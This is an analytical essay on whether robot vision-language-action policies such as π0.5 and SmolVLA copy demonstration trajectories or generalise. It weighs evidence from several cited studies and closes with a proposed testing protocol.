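In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), annotators compared 381 π0.5 rollouts in altered LIBERO scenes with the original behaviour, the requested behaviour and other demonstrated tasks. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the rollouts and met the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%. Excluding two kinds of change under which the old behaviour could still be right leaves 291 rollouts, and the robot followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of those. On the Goal suite, an automatic check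 for the nearest trajectory agreed with the annotators in 88% of the usable retrieval cases, but resemblance to a familiar behaviour doesn't by itself establish that the policy copied it.

The tests on the Object suite are evidence against exact copying. When two objects swapped places, the robot often went to the target's usual place and chose the wrong object. When the target moved by 10 cm, the robot followed it. The researchers combined the two changes in nine scenes, and each time the robot tracked the displaced object near the target's usual place instead of the object named in the instruction. The policy chose its target by location but adjusted its movement to the actual position of the object there.

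A 10 cm shift moves the target outside its 5 cm training square, so a recording replayed unchanged should have missed it. Repeated lookups using the wrist camera could still have followed the object. Comparing the first few chunks with the recordings would test that explanation.

π0 did worse in a similar test. According to *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025), its success fell to 15% when the target moved 10 cm along one axis and to 5% at 15 cm. When the target moved 10 cm along both axes, which is about 14 cm in total, success was 30%. Distance from the old position alone therefore doesn't predict failure. The paper suggests that the diagonal shift matched the areas covered in training better, in which case distance to the nearest demonstration might still predict it.

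### Why a failed reach doesn't prove lookup

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) traced the tendency of six VLAs to return to familiar locations to shortcuts based on the scene and the instruction. In π0.5, the network still located the moved object, and this information pulled the action towards it, but a more direct influence of the instruction often overrode that pull. Separating the two influences improved both reaching and task success, without retraining the policy or giving it the target's location. The policy could therefore reach some new positions that it failed to reach by default.

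*Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) similarly finds that local manipulation skills stayed largely usable, and attributes most failures to choosing the target and the route. Its system used GPT-6 Astra to find the target and guide the arm through free space, and left fine manipulation to π0.5, which had been trained to recover from disturbed poses.

A policy can also compute the wrong position. Suppose the bottle stood 20 cm to the left of the basket in every demonstration, and the network learned to infer the bottle's position from the basket's. If someone moves only the basket, the hand will reach for an empty spot where no demonstrator reached. A policy that copied the demonstrations would go to where the bottle stood in them, so we can tell the two explanations apart by where the hand goes.

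In the opening example of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the researchers moved a basket five centimetres to the left, and the policy put the soup on the floor beside the table. An unchanged recording would have released the soup about five centimetres from the right place, so unless the soup bounced off the rim, the policy must have produced a different movement.

The place where the robot's hand ends up doesn't always show whether the policy copied a recording or followed a learned rule. A rule that ties "salad dressing" to a fixed spot sends the hand to the same place as a copied recording would. The researcher then has to compare the whole path with the recordings, because a copy should also reproduce the small detours of one particular demonstrator.

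### New positions as demonstrations grow

*DemoGen* (2025) trained a diffusion policy that receives 3D point clouds to press a button, then mapped where it worked by testing it with the button at 441 positions on a 30 × 40 cm area. The policy worked roughly within the combined areas around the demonstrated positions. With nine demonstrations spread over the table, it worked over an area much larger than nine times the area from a single demonstration. If each demonstration worked only within a fixed radius, nine could cover at most nine times the area of one, so the policy was probably combining them. Adding many more demonstrations in the same region barely moved the outer boundary, and using a smaller button shrank the area where the policy worked.

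Neighbour mixing should produce this pattern of success between demonstrations and failure beyond them. But a rule that fails outside the demonstrated area would produce the same map, because the map records only whether the button went down. The direction of the failed reaches would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A second task required the robot to pick up a peg and insert it into a socket with a tolerance of 1 cm. Each object could be anywhere in its own 40 × 20 cm area, and training sets ranged from 25 to 400 demonstrations. Performance rose by 37% when the training set grew from 100 to 150 demonstrations, but by only 6% from 150 to 200.

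A rough calculation suggests that copying can't explain this gain. If 150 demonstrations lie at random positions, about 44% of new peg positions are within 1 cm of a demonstrated one. The peg and socket are both that close to demonstrated positions in about 20% of new scenes. If the 37% gain is in percentage points, the policy succeeded in at least 37% of the test scenes. Repeated lookups might explain some of the difference, but mixing or a rule explains it more easily.

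Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested two VLAs in a simulation with five objects on a table and an instruction to grasp one of them. They trained the policies on successful reaches by a reinforcement-learning agent, and widened the area in which each object could appear. The table gives percentages of 100 rollouts:

| Policy and area per object | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
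|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, whole 35 × 50 cm table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5, 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5, whole table | 6 | 15 | 16 |

Across the whole table, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations left SmolVLA's success rate at 1% and raised π0.5's only from 4% to 6%. In most failures, the arm grasped smoothly and without hesitation at a seemingly arbitrary place.

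A lookup keyed on the named object's position should have succeeded here, even though the behaviour looks like a lookup. If the 10,000 demonstrations were split evenly among the five objects, each object had 2,000, or more than one per square centimetre of table. For about 97% of target positions, such a lookup would have found a demonstration within 1 cm. The failure must therefore come largely from not locating the named object, which would make both a lookup and a rule fail. Even with only one object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in 15% of rollouts.

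The training may also have been too short to show what more data can do. By default, it used 30,000 steps of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples in total, which is fewer than the about 5 million time steps in 100,000 demonstrations. The π0.5 settings also limited training to the action expert, so the backbone couldn't adapt to the new scenes.

Emukpere and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on combinations of objects and places withheld from training. During training, each object appeared in three of five small regions, and every region appeared with some object. The policy succeeded in 44% of rollouts with familiar combinations and 0% with new ones. The hand ended near the named object in 100% of rollouts with familiar combinations, but only 2% with new ones. A policy that located the object and reached for it should have done much better on the new combinations. Emukpere and colleagues conclude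 that the policy had learned associations between objects and locations, which it could have stored in either a retrieval key or a faulty rule.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that policies generalised better when trained on more objects or environments, even when the number of demonstrations stayed roughly the same. Both accounts predict this, because more varied data give a lookup closer matches and make a spurious rule harder to learn.

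### Removing demonstrations and retraining

A movement can closely match a recording without depending on it. Removing the recording and retraining the policy tests for this dependence directly. If the movement stays the same, the policy didn't need that recording.

It matters which demonstration the researcher removes. Suppose there are six, with the cup at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm, and the correct reach equals the cup's position. The table gives the reach in centimetres before and after removing the demonstration at the tested position:

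| Policy | Cup at 4 cm | Cup at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4 → 2 or 6 | 10 → 8 |
| Kernel average, h = 2 cm | 4.03 → 4.04 | 8.96 → 7.58 |
| Linear rule | 4 → 4 | 10 → 10 |

All three policies behave differently from one another when the missing recording is at the edge. When it is in the middle, the neighbours on either side make up for it, so a policy that mixes recordings looks like one that follows a rule.

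Removing a demonstration still can't distinguish copying from a learned rule by itself, because a learned rule also depends on its data. In the earlier case with demonstrations only at 0 and 10 cm, a linear model whose slope starts at zero learns to reach 4 cm for a cup at 4 cm. Trained without the 10 cm demonstration, it keeps a slope of zero and reaches 0 cm. A copying policy reaches 0 cm either way, so the removal changes the rule's output but not the copying policy's. The test is informative only if the remaining demonstrations are enough to determine the rule.

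Retraining also changes a network for reasons unrelated to the missing demonstration, such as the order of the training examples. For comparison, the researcher should therefore retrain on the full dataset with several random seeds, and retrain without the same number of distant demonstrations. When several demonstrations are nearly identical, the researcher has to remove them all at once. This would be practical for a small policy like the one He and colleagues trained to grasp cups, but large VLAs take too long to retrain for every demonstration.

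### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied the method to diffusion policies. If $f$ is some measure of the policy's output, $\ell(z_i)$ the loss on training example $i$, and $n$ the number of examples, removing example $i$ changes $f$ by approximately

$$\Delta_i f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

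Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $\theta$ are the network's parameters. The formula estimates how the parameters would change if the example no longer contributed to the loss, and how that would change $f$. Agia and colleagues take $f$ to be the log-probability of each action the robot performed. They add up the effects of every frame in a demonstration, weighting successful rollouts positively and failed ones negatively. They then rank the demonstrations by this total and retrain on the best ones.

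On Lift, a simulated task from the Robomimic set, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration reduced success. The policy may need a demonstration near every test position on Square, or it may need all the data to learn a precise enough rule, so this contrast doesn't favour either account.

A real-robot test shows how the method can expose a spurious cue. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background. With a white background at test time, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. Using influence scores to select demonstrations raised success to 84%. This improvement doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because rebalancing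 the data would correct the error whether the background was part of a retrieval key or an input to a learned rule.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the influence calculation practical for π0, reducing it from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. On 50 simulated two-arm tasks, training on a selected half of the 2,500 demonstrations gave 43.36% success, compared with 43.42% for the full set. On six real tasks with randomised object positions, training on a selected two thirds raised success from 60.0% to 68.0%, while a random two thirds lowered it to 50.0%. These results are weak evidence of how the policy chooses its movement, because bad demonstrations can harm both a lookup that retrieves them and a rule fitted to them. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also ranks demonstrations by influence, but it uses their effect on validation loss, which is even weaker evidence.

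The influences on a single action would distinguish the accounts better than these totals. If the expert is copying, nearly all the influence should come from one recording or its near-duplicates. But a rule can also depend mainly on a few demonstrations, as the linear model does on the cup at 10 cm.

The estimate is also least reliable when copying is most plausible. If a network fits every demonstration perfectly, the gradient of each example's loss is zero, and so is every estimated influence. In the two-cup example, the estimated effect of removing the demonstration at 10 cm is zero, but retraining without it moves the reach from 4 cm to 0 cm. Real policies keep some training error, and practical methods approximate $H$, so their scores aren't exactly zero. These scores are still best used to choose which demonstrations to remove before retraining.

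### A protocol for one policy

The simplest case is one task with one movable object. *GAE* (2025) used a projector to mark a 7 × 10 grid on a table and reserved some cells for testing. A similar grid would work here, with cells left out of the demonstrations inside the demonstrated area and beyond one edge. The object must stay within reach and in view of the cameras at every position. The demonstrators should vary something unrelated to the object's position, such as the height of the motion's arc, so that copies of a demonstration are recognisable.

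1. **Move the object without running the robot.** Capture observations at 1 cm intervals, from inside the demonstrated area to beyond its edge. Keep the checkpoint, instruction, arm pose, lighting and other objects fixed, and use the same 20 noise seeds everywhere. Plot each seed separately. Copying gives steps, mixing gives a curve that flattens at the edge, and a rule gives a line that continues. If the line continues, the policy isn't limited to recorded movements over that range, and there is no need to retrain it.
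2. **Find the retrieval key.** If the outputs stay within the recorded range, change the wrist image, the fixed camera's image and the arm's pose one at a time. Use half the scenes to fit a key and a bandwidth, then leave both unchanged.
3. **Predict the other half.** Build a k-NN policy with that key, as Grachev and colleagues did with theirs, and compare its chunks with the trained policy's. Include scenes in which the trained policy fails. Fit a simple rule to the same data as a competitor.
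4. **Remove demonstrations and retrain.** Remove all the recordings near one position at the edge, and in a separate run those near one position in the middle. Use at least three training seeds, plus the control that removes distant demonstrations.

The policy can fairly be called a copying lookup if the fixed key predicts which recording the policy reproduces in new scenes, including when it fails, and if its output matches that recording about as closely as it does at demonstrated positions. After the removal, the output should also move to the recording that the key ranks next. For neighbour mixing, the same key and bandwidth should predict the blend better than the fitted rule does, both before and after the removal. A high success rate for the k-NN policy isn't enough to justify either label, and the result applies only to the checkpoint, task and range of positions tested.
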